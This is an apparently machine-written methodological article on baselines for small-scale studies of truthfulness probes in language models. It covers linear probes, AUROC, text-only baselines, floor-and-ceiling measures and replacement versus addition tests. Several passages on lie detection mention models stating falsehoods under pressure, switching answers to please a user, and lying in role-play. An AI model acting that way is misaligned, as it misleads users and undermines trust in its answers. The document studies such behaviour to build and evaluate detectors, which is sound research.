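# Choosing Baselines for Small-Scale Studies of Truthfulness Probes in Language Models

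## Truthfulness detectors and the part a baseline plays

A truthfulness detector scores a statement, or a language model's answer to a question, for truth or correctness. Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, and a working detector would let a user or developer flag the false parts. Some detectors use only the text, or the model's answers and the probabilities it gives them. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, which are numbers the model computes while processing the text. A baseline is a simpler or established method run on the same task, and a new detector's score is hard to interpret without a baseline's score to compare it with.

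### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) for every token and computes a new one, also using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write the output of layer $i$ for a text $x$ as $h_i(x)$, a table with one row of $d$ numbers per token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$. A ten-token sentence yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and most probes use only one of them.

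The best layer to probe has to be found by experiment. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of three models. On ordinary-language datasets, the best layers were between 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and between 19 and 25 of 28 for Qwen.

Detectors usually read the activation at the last token, because it can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) offer some evidence for this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a verdict. They then swapped in single activations from a second run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. One of the groups of activations that moved the verdict was over the end of the statement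 and its full stop. The last token is a worse choice when the model writes a longer answer of its own. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) finds a stronger signal at the exact answer tokens, such as "Columbia" in "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to any fixed position, because the model may not carry the signal to the last token.

### How a probe learns

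A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds the products up with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Logistic regression is the most common way to find $w$ and $b$. It minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the same probe to a different label. It adds a penalty $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$ to keep the weights small, and it tunes $\alpha$ on separate data.

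Take a toy model whose activations have two numbers instead of 4,096:

| Statement | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 1 (true) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (2, 3) | 1 (true) |
| Paris is in Japan | (0, 1) | 0 (false) |
| Tokyo is in France | (−1, 3) | 0 (false) |

Training starts with all weights at zero, so every statement scores 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss is the average of (score − label) × activation, which is (−0.75, 0). A step of size one against it gives $w = (0.75, 0)$. The four scores become 0.90, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.32, and the loss falls to 0.35. The second number in the activation only distinguishes Paris from Tokyo, and this step gives it no weight. Further steps also adjust $b$ and bring the scores of the false statements below 0.5.

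The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean probe, needs no such steps. It subtracts the mean activation of the false statements, (−0.5, 2), from that of the true ones, (2.5, 2), and uses the result, $\theta = (3, 0)$, as its weights on centred data. A new statement with activation (2, 0) lies at (1, −2) from the overall mean of (1, 2); its dot product with $\theta$ is 3, and $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. For test data drawn from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark also multiply by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s. They prefer the plain difference because logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with that direction. In their larger models, the two probes classified about equally well. When they added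 each probe's direction to the model's activations to flip its true-or-false answers, the mass-mean direction worked better in seven of eight conditions.

A small neural network can also draw curved boundaries between the classes. The best-known example is Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, which has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) recounts that they trained it for five epochs on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. The extra capacity often makes little difference. Across Aiersilan's twelve combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC (a measure of ranking defined below) of a neural-network probe never differed from that of the linear one by more than 0.01. All these probes learn from labels, unlike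 unsupervised probes, which search for a truth direction without them.

Graph-based detectors use a graph built from the model's computation instead of a single activation. Some graphs link neurons whose activity is correlated across the tokens of a text, as in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025). Others link tokens by attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attribution graphs link learned features (patterns that a separately trained network extracts from activations) by how much one feature contributes to another.

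### Three labels that go by the name of truth

"Truthfulness" covers at least three different labels, and papers often move between them without notice.

*Statement truth* is a property of a sentence that a researcher gives to the model rather than one the model writes. Marks and Tegmark use this label and explicitly exclude question answering, deception and compliance with instructions.

*Answer correctness* is a property of the model's own output. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses triples of a question, the answer that a given model generated, and a label for whether that answer is wrong. The labels therefore depend on which model is used.

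Whether a model is *lying* depends on both what it outputs and what it represents as true. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model has the right answer. Researchers cannot look up what a model represents as true in a reference work, so they question the model. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model a question several times without pressure, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and compare that belief with its statement under pressure.

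One question shows how the labels come apart. The capital of South Carolina is Columbia.

| Situation | Sentence true? | Model's answer correct? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher feeds in "The capital is Charleston" | No | No answer to grade | No answer to grade |
| The model answers "Charleston", and does so whenever asked | No | No | No |
| The model answers "Columbia" when asked plainly, but "Charleston" to a user who insists on it | No | No | Yes |
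| The model answers "Charleston" when asked plainly, but "Columbia" to a user who insists on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether obvious role-play can count as lying. Ren and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark because it may not trigger genuine deceit. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, include it because the user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. They tell a model to be a staunch conspiracy theorist, ask whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, and label "yes" a lie because the same model consistently says "no" as an ordinary assistant. A detector could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if both experiments are sound.

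In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five types of true and false statements, from definitions to ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own type. On cases where the model had switched its answer to please a user, the same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the model's activations contain a shared signal that the probes trained only on statement truth did not pick up.

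Each type of label also has its own shortcuts. A detector of answer correctness can score well by recognising hard questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports a strong signal straight after the prompt, before the model has written any answer. Lie detectors can instead pick up whether the model followed instructions. von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Many existing probes tracked compliance or the likelihood of the text, and each of the eight they examined failed at least one of their three tests. Labels of statement truth record what people know, which a model may not have learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", a false statement about a city whose name may never have appeared in the model's training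 data.

### AUROC and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items a detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one 0.5, and a reversed one 0.

Suppose a detector scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.7 and 0.2. AUROC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. The statement at 0.9 scores higher than both false ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than only the one at 0.2. That is four of six pairs, an AUROC of 0.67. Accuracy on the same five statements depends on the threshold. At 0.5 the detector gets three right, or 0.60, the same as calling every statement true. At 0.3 it gets four right, or 0.80.

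The two measures can also diverge in real results. Aiersilan's linear probe on Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 0.933 on a synthetic set of simple facts, because the ranking was almost perfect but the fixed threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place. A study that tunes the threshold for one method and fixes it for another is partly comparing thresholds. AUROC avoids that problem but does not show whether a usable threshold exists on new data.

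### Why 0.80 means nothing by itself

A baseline shows how much of a score a detector could get without the thing the study claims to have found. For example, if a small model answers one question in five correctly, a "detector" that labels every answer incorrect has an accuracy of 0.80. This case is easy to catch because the detector's AUROC is only 0.5, but other cases are harder.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited several published probing results and computed how well simple inputs could do without the language model. In one of them, a probe predicts the state of each square from a network trained on the board game Othello, where a move flips the opponent's discs. A classifier that used who had placed each disc, and ignored flips, scored 0.80. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74, which was well above chance (0.46) but below the simpler classifier.

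Garg calls the score from such simple inputs a floor and the best score reachable from the full input a ceiling, and reports the part of the gap that a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Marks and Tegmark's statements about companies, word and letter counts alone give an accuracy of 0.53. A probe at 0.80 would recover about 57% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On their statements of the form "x is larger than y", the same counts give 0.99, presumably because a sentence that opens with "ninety" is usually true, so a probe at 0.80 would score below the baseline. The reliability of $U$ depends on both of its reference points. A stronger text classifier would raise the floor, and for truth datasets Garg has to set the ceiling at 1 because nobody can estimate it.

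A baseline must also have a fair chance at the task. Aiersilan compared probes with methods that sample several answers from the model and measure how much they disagree. The probes scored from 0.904 to 1.000 AUROC, and no sampling method exceeded 0.541. But the dataset supplied the answers to be judged, and the sampling methods never received them. As Aiersilan points out, how much the model's own answers vary has little to do with whether a supplied answer is true. The gap of at least 0.367 is therefore not evidence that probes are better at detecting a model's own errors.

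### What changes at small scale

A small-scale study is done by one research group, using models of up to a few billion parameters, one or two datasets, and a few hundred to a few thousand labelled items. Aiersilan's study uses slightly larger models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and four datasets, but is otherwise typical. It uses at most 400 items per dataset and runs in four to eight hours on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Such studies have the merit of needing few resources to run and repeat, and the baseline matters more in them.

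Aiersilan's split of 400 items leaves 280 for training, while each activation has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. With more weights than items, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training data, even a random one, so only held-out scores are informative. The held-out part has 80 items. If they are independent, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.71 to 0.89. Many claimed improvements over a baseline would fall within that range. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) follows a common design and trains a separate probe for every combination of model, language, token position and layer. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, which puts a baseline that gets a single try at a disadvantage.

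A text-only explanation is most plausible in the smaller models that small studies can run. In LLaMA-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark found that number statements clustered by surface traits, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions. They shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Internal access also may not help. Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found settings in which common probes did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true.

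A larger research programme has ways besides the baseline to expose a shortcut, since a probe that relies on one dataset's wording will probably fail on other datasets or when another group tests it. In a small study, a single group chooses the one or two datasets, tunes the new method and decides how much effort to put into the competing methods, so most of the protection against a false result has to come from the baseline it picks.

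## Matching the baseline to the claim

The baseline a study needs depends on the claim it makes. An AUROC of 0.85 could support the claim that a probe detects truth that can't be inferred from the wording alone, or the claim that it outperforms existing detectors. Testing the first claim requires comparing the probe with a text classifier, while the second requires a well-tuned competing detector. Studies of truthfulness detectors tend to make one or more of five claims.

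| Claim | Baseline it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth can be decoded beyond the wording | A text-only baseline with the same training and test items | Text features and activation together score no higher than text features alone |
| The internal state holds more than the output shows | Output baselines: the model's verdict when asked, and the probabilities it gives to the text or answer | Adding the activation to these scores brings no gain |
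| The new detector beats existing ones | The strongest existing detectors, with as much tuning as the new one | One of them scores as high on the same test items |
| Graph structure adds to activations | A probe on the activations that go into the graph | Activations and graph together score no higher than activations alone |
| The detector is worth its cost in use | The cheapest detector the user could run instead | The cheaper detector catches as many errors with no more false alarms |

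A null result refutes a claim only if its confidence interval excludes any gain large enough to matter. With 80 test items, the interval around an estimated gain of zero is usually wide enough to include a useful gain, so the result doesn't settle the claim.

A model computes its activations from the words, so in principle the text already contains whatever the activations contain about the label, but a classifier may find that information easier to use in the activations. A small classifier trained on a few hundred statements cannot learn from letters alone that the scholar Olaus Rudbeck spoke Swedish, while a model trained on text about him may encode that fact in a form a linear probe can use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this difference as usable information, meaning how much a given family of classifiers can improve its predictions from an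 input. For example, an encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about the topic, but a linear classifier can use only the plain one. A claim that a probe finds something "beyond the wording" is therefore relative to a type of classifier and, in a small study, to an amount of training data, so the text-only baseline should have the same type of classifier and the same amount of training data as the probe.

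The same reasoning applies to graphs. An algorithm builds the graph from activations, so the graph can make information easier to use but cannot contain any that the full set of activations lacks. If a graph-based detector reads all 32 layers and the competing probe reads one, a performance gap between them may come from the other 31 layers rather than from the graph's links.

A claim to beat existing detectors depends on how much effort the researchers put into getting good results from those detectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a fair test of such a claim in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained new probes on the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. The competitors were five ordinary classifiers, from logistic regression to a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose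 from. On each of 113 datasets, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC, once choosing from only the five competitors and once with the new probes added. They ended up picking the new probes on 14 datasets, yet the average test score fell slightly. The new probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, so a study with one or two datasets could easily have reported a win. This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. When they corrupted the training labels or changed the style of the test text, they instead compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression.

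Whether a detector is worth the extra work depends on how someone will use it. Suppose a reviewer can check only 50 of 1,000 answers. If 31 of the 50 answers that a graph-based detector ranks as most suspicious are wrong, compared with 30 of the linear probe's top 50, building the graphs helps the reviewer find just one more error. AUROC over all 1,000 answers doesn't measure this gain, because it depends mostly on how the detector ranks answers the reviewer won't read. Claims about benefits other than accuracy also need a baseline. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed useful to Kantamneni and colleagues for finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but they later got similar results with simpler methods.

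### Replacement and addition

A study can compare a new method A with a baseline B in two ways. It can run A in place of B, or it can give a classifier both and see what A adds. With $S$ for the score on test data:

$$\text{replacement} = S(A) - S(B), \qquad \text{addition} = S(A, B) - S(B)$$

Hewitt and colleagues call the addition test conditional probing. In their version, one probe gets the baseline's vector followed by the activation, and the other gets the same vector followed by zeros, so that both inputs have the same length.

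The two comparisons can disagree. For example, a hypothetical test set has 60 statements comparing numbers and 40 about cities, with half of each group true. The text classifier gets every number statement right and performs at chance on the city statements, while the probe does the reverse.

| | Numbers right (of 60) | Cities right (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (B) | 60 | 20 | 0.80 |
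| Probe (A) | 30 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 60 | 40 | 1.00 |

Replacing the text classifier with the probe changes the score by −0.10, while adding the probe to the classifier changes it by +0.20. The text classifier is therefore the better choice for someone installing a single detector. But the gain from addition clearly shows that the activations contain information about truth that the wording does not reveal, which the replacement test alone would have missed.

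Hewitt and colleagues described a similar case from grammar. Most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a classifier that knows only the word does well. By replacement, an activation that encoded only the exceptions would score worse than this classifier, even though it holds exactly the part that needs context. They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers on top of its word vectors. For predicting parts of speech, the first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits by replacement and the second scored 0.16. By addition they scored 0.22 and 0.20, half the gap. In RoBERTa, a model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers when measured by replacement. Measuring by addition showed that these layers lose mainly what the word vectors already supply.

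Claims that use "beyond", "more than" or "adds" need an addition test, which compares the baseline alone with the baseline and probe together. Claims that one detector is better or more efficient than another need a replacement test, which compares the probe alone with the baseline alone. With enough data, a probe that wins the replacement test must also win the addition test, because a classifier given both inputs can ignore the baseline. A clear win by replacement therefore supports a "beyond" claim without a further test. A loss by replacement doesn't settle the claim, because the probe may still add information to the baseline, so the table lists only addition results as refuting these claims.

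This logic can fail in small samples because a classifier with both inputs has more parameters to fit, and it may do worse than the baseline alone even when the activation contains new information. One remedy is to replace the baseline's thousands of word counts with its score, a single number. The scores for the training items have to come from a baseline that was not trained on those items, or the combined classifier will give them too much weight.

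### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A raw gain is hard to compare across datasets, because some leave more to gain than others. Garg's $U$ allows for this, because it divides the probe's lead over the floor by the gap between floor and ceiling. For a numerical label $T$, declared simple inputs $O$ and the full input $I$, the two reference points are

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

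Each is the share of the variation in the label that the best possible predictor could explain from those inputs. The headroom is the difference between them. For true/false labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance and estimates the floor by fitting several classifiers to the simple inputs, from a linear one to boosted decision trees. He picks the best on validation data and scores it once on the test data.

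Headroom can vanish because the simple inputs already determine the label, which raises the floor to the ceiling, as in the number comparisons. It can also vanish because even the full input does not settle the label, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. For example, the statement "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", from one of the truth datasets, has no clear answer. When little headroom is left, $U$ becomes erratic. Garg also examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Word patterns in the conversation already gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. For education, where the floor is 0.97, a probe scoring 0.96 has a $U$ of −0.24, and one scoring 0.93 has a $U$ of −1.17. Garg compares the raw scores for these probes instead of using $U$.

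One of Garg's controlled experiments shows how the ceiling affects the gain. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies into one estimate, a task simple enough for him to compute both reference points exactly. He then changed the mix of noise in the data. With linear classifiers throughout, the gain from adding the activation to the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95. The smaller gain therefore reflected a change in the data rather than a worse representation in the model. The ceiling is unknown for truth datasets, so gains of 0.10 on one and 0.05 on another could be the same share of the headroom.

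A reference point that is too low makes $U$ too high. Suppose a probe scores 0.80, the true floor is 0.60 and the true ceiling 0.90:

| | Floor | Ceiling | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Weak text classifier, floor too low | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Ceiling too low | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the floor is too low, the probe gets credit for performance that a better text classifier could match, and a ceiling that is too low shrinks the range the probe has to cover. Garg sets the ceiling at 1 for truth datasets, which is conservative because it can only lower a positive $U$. His floor is based on counts of short word and letter sequences, and it could still be too low and inflate $U$.

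$U$ compares a probe with the floor by replacement, so it has the weakness of that comparison. In the invented example above, the probe at 0.70 against a floor of 0.80 has a $U$ of −0.5, although it has complete information about cities. Garg defines a second version that uses the score of both inputs together in the numerator, and this version gives 1 in the example. With ample data, the plain $U$ can understate what an activation adds but not overstate it, so a negative value is a reason to run the addition test. Garg ran this test on the linear probe for black, white and empty squares on the Othello board mentioned earlier. Disc placement alone scored 0.768, and placement and activation together scored 0.767, so the probe's failure to beat the simple inputs was not an artefact of the comparison.

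### How much wording explains in the true/false datasets

The statements that Marks and Tegmark collected are among the standard test material for truth probes, and a small study may well start from them. The sets range from 354 negated translations to 31,960 assorted facts. This is how well Garg's word and letter patterns alone predict the label when training and test statements come from the same set:

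| Dataset | Example or template | Accuracy from word patterns (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) |
| Negated cities | The city of … is not in … | 0.45 (0.39–0.50) |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor' | 0.65 (0.52–0.76) |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word … does not mean … | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) |
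| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) |
| Smaller than | The same pairs with "smaller" | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) |
| Two cities joined by "and" | It is the case both that … and that … | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) |
| Two cities joined by "or" | It is the case either that … or that … | 0.53 (0.48–0.59) |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |
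| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) |
| Assorted facts | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish | 0.53 (0.52–0.54) |

Most of the sets are near chance because of how Marks and Tegmark designed them. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement, choosing the false country in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. A sentence that ends in "China" is therefore no more likely to be true than any other. For pairs of statements joined by "and", they made each half true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the whole is true half the time.

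The number sets have no such protection. They contain 1,980 statements, covering every ordered pair of 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so each number appears in 88 statements. A linear text classifier only has to learn a weight for each number word in each position, with larger numbers getting higher weights in first position and lower weights in second. The two weights then add up to a positive value when the first number is larger.

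Training on one set and testing on another is more informative, since cues in the wording of one rarely carry over. For this comparison Garg trained the text classifier on the same source data as the published difference-of-means probes and tested it on the same target:

| Training data | Test data | Word patterns | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model | $U$, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
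| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 | not applicable |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 | not applicable |

For the translations, $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$. Across the floor's interval, from 0.44 to 0.55, $U$ falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. So the two number datasets are useful as training data for a test on other datasets, even though tests within them are worthless.

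A text classifier that has seen only number words could hardly do better than chance on Spanish vocabulary, so the high $U$ does not rule out that the probe tracks how plausible a text is. On the translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the statement. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no truth value, whose last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely, and those probes were also accurate on the translations. The negated translations are better evidence against this explanation. Their correlation is −0.89, because the likely completion after "does not mean" usually makes the statement false. In the training data, the correlation is 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for negated cities. A probe that tracked only plausibility would have done badly on part of its training data and worse than chance on the test, but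 the published probes reached 0.96 and 0.99.

That comparison still does not show that the internal state holds more information than the output, because the output includes the model's own verdict. Marks and Tegmark used that verdict as a baseline. They gave the model a few labelled statements, had it continue with TRUE or FALSE, and set the threshold so that half the statements counted as true. They called this "a surprisingly weak baseline".

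The method breaks down in the last two rows of the table, where the floor is far below chance. "Smaller than" contains the same pairs as "larger than" with the labels reversed, so a classifier that has learned the wording of one gets every statement in the other wrong. The reversal between cities and negated cities is similar, because one of the tree-based classifiers had memorised which city goes with which country, and the added "not" reversed the correct answers. Neither 0.35 nor 0.00 can be the best score reachable from the wording, because always answering "true" would reach 0.50 on balanced data. Putting them into the formula produces meaningless results. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55 on "smaller than", barely above chance, but would be credited with 55% of the headroom. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe got 93% of the statements wrong and would still have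 a positive $U$. Garg reports only the raw accuracies in such cases. An estimate slightly below 0.50, like the 0.46 for cities, is ordinary sampling noise and does no harm.

### The objection that no baseline is enough

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that any of these baselines can show what a representation contains. They studied grammar probes, which are typically used to claim that a word's activation encodes the structure of its sentence. From a single word's activation in BERT, an early language model, a small classifier could identify the next word 62% of the time and the previous one 51% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. A grammar probe might work from a compressed copy of the neighbouring words and learn the grammar during its own training. They call this the context-only hypothesis and ask whether any baseline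 in the literature can reject it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann find four types of baseline, and none can show that a model's activations encode grammar. Random vectors for words and random labels for words test only how much a probe can memorise. The model's plain word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so an activation that copied the neighbours would beat them without encoding any grammar. A randomly initialised network does mix in the neighbours, but a trained network may beat it just by compressing them better. A decisive baseline would have to be the same representation with only the grammar removed, and they think nobody can construct one without first understanding the model completely.

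Weakening the probe does not help either. If an activation encoded grammar directly, its advantage should be greatest for probes with few training examples, but Kunz and Kuhlmann found the reverse. With up to 1,024 examples, probes on BERT's plain word vectors labelled grammatical relations better than probes on its sixth layer, which was the best layer with all 4,096 examples. A study with a few hundred items could therefore rank two representations in the wrong order. Kunz and Kuhlmann still allow a claim about how easily a classifier learns the task from a given representation.

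The same objection applies to truth probes. A classifier that uses only word patterns performs at chance on the cities dataset, so a probe that succeeds there must use something the model has added. That could be the truth of the statement, how often the city and the country occur together, or whether most people believe the claim. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

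The best reply is to use a nested series of baselines instead of looking for one decisive baseline. Each baseline in the series has all the inputs of the one before it and some more. Garg does this for the Othello network. The table gives $U$ for two probes that predict whether a square is black, white or empty.

| Inputs of the baseline | Floor | $U$, nonlinear probe (0.89) | $U$, linear probe (0.74) |
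|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Also how recent moves relate to the square | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

Both probes seem to have found something when compared with the simplest baseline. The nonlinear probe keeps a good part of its lead over the richest baseline, which leaves out only the flipping of discs, but the linear probe has no lead left. A series of baselines for truth could begin with sentence length, go on to word patterns, then add the probability of the statement and finally the model's verdict when asked. Authors can then name the baseline in their conclusion, as in "a linear probe with 280 training items adds 0.06 AUROC to word patterns and the model's own probabilities". A reader who thinks of another shortcut can add it to the series and test it. Garg recommends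 fixing the inputs and the label before looking at any probe score, which also keeps authors from ending the series at the last baseline their probe beats.

A series of baselines tests only the correlates that researchers thought to include, so it cannot show that the activation represents truth rather than some other correlate. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which requires intervening on the activations. These gaps may not matter for a detector that only has to flag false answers, because a correlate that stays reliable in use is good enough. A paper that claims to have found the model's representation of truth needs more evidence than baselines can provide.

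Even the smaller claim may hold for only one model. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) used the addition test and a version of it in which the baseline is the layer just below. They tested part-of-speech tags in BERT models for seven languages. For each word's most common tag in English BERT, the best layer was the fourth when the layer replaced the word vectors, the tenth when it was added to them, and the first when it was added to the layer below. All three results are correct, since each comparison measures something different. But the order in which the models appeared to learn easy and hard tags also changed from one language's model to the next, and Kunz and Kuhlmann take this as a reason to question probing in general. A small study that finds a gain over its whole series of baselines in one model supports a claim about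 that model, and testing a second model is the easiest way to find out whether the claim extends further.

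## Baselines that see only the text

The cheapest baselines in such a series see only the text and run in minutes on a laptop.

### From length to a sentence encoder

A text-only baseline should see all the text the model had processed when the probe read its activation, including any system prompt, and no later text. If the probe reads the last token of a question, the baseline classifier should therefore see only the question. If the probe reads the end of the answer, the classifier should see both the question and the answer.

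| Baseline | Features | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens and characters | Wrong items are longer or shorter than right ones |
| Word n-grams | Counts of single words and of neighbouring pairs | Telltale words, such as a country that occurs mostly in false statements |
| Character n-grams | Counts of runs of two to five characters | Digits, punctuation, spelling, word endings |
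| Question only | N-grams of the question | Some topics or types of question are harder |
| Answer only | N-grams of the answer | Refusals, hedges, formatting, habitual guesses |
| Sentence encoder | A vector from a small network that summarises a text | Topic and phrasing that word counts miss |

A classifier that uses only length comes first because it has one or two weights and can hardly overfit, even with 280 training items. N-grams capture far more of the text, but most of them occur only once or twice in a small training set, so a near-chance score from an n-gram classifier trained on 280 items is weak evidence that the wording is uninformative. A sentence encoder helps because it gives similar vectors to sentences that share a topic but few words. *Beyond ROUGE* (2025) instead gets compact features by arranging n-gram counts in a tensor, and trains a classifier on the tensor's singular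 values.

Text-only baselines should be run on the question alone, the answer alone, and the two together. A linear classifier on the joint n-grams adds a score for the question's words to a score for the answer's words, so it cannot learn that "Paris" fits France and "Tokyo" fits Japan. It can only learn that some questions are hard and that some answers are more likely to be false, and the separate runs show which of the two it is using.

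Each baseline uses the same training and validation data as the probe. The n-gram baseline is a logistic regression with a vocabulary built only from the training texts and less weight on n-grams that occur in most texts. Its penalty strength and n-gram range both need tuning, since a probe selected from 32 layers and five penalty strengths is the best of 160 candidates. A tree-based classifier fitted to length is also worth including, since very short and very long answers may both be wrong more often than those in between. The floor is the test score of the baseline that did best on the validation data.

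Answer-only baselines matter most when the dataset supplies the answers, because the right and wrong ones often come from different writers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors of hallucinations (wrong or unsupported output) on six datasets. Four of these put a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. The paper also computed the similarity between the n-gram weights of the hallucinated answer and those of the reference answer. This score alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On these four datasets, it explained 81% of the variance in the detectors' AUROC. On the two datasets of freely written answers, it was at chance.

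The similarity check can't serve as a practical detector because it needs the reference answer, which users don't have. It also doesn't show how well a classifier would do given only the answer, and a chance-level score doesn't rule out cues such as length. On HaluBench, one of the two freely written sets, two supervised probes reached about 0.91 while the check stayed near 0.50. That result would be stronger if an ordinary answer-only classifier were tested on the same set.

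### When the encoder knows the answer

A larger encoder usually raises the baseline's accuracy, but at some size the baseline stops testing wording alone. A language model with 4 billion parameters may have stored the fact that Bissau is not in Congo. If such a model matches the probe on statements about cities, the probe may still be using a fact encoded in the activation, while the text-only classifier uses the same fact stored in its own weights. The comparison can then help in choosing a detector, but it can't show whether the probe relies only on wording.

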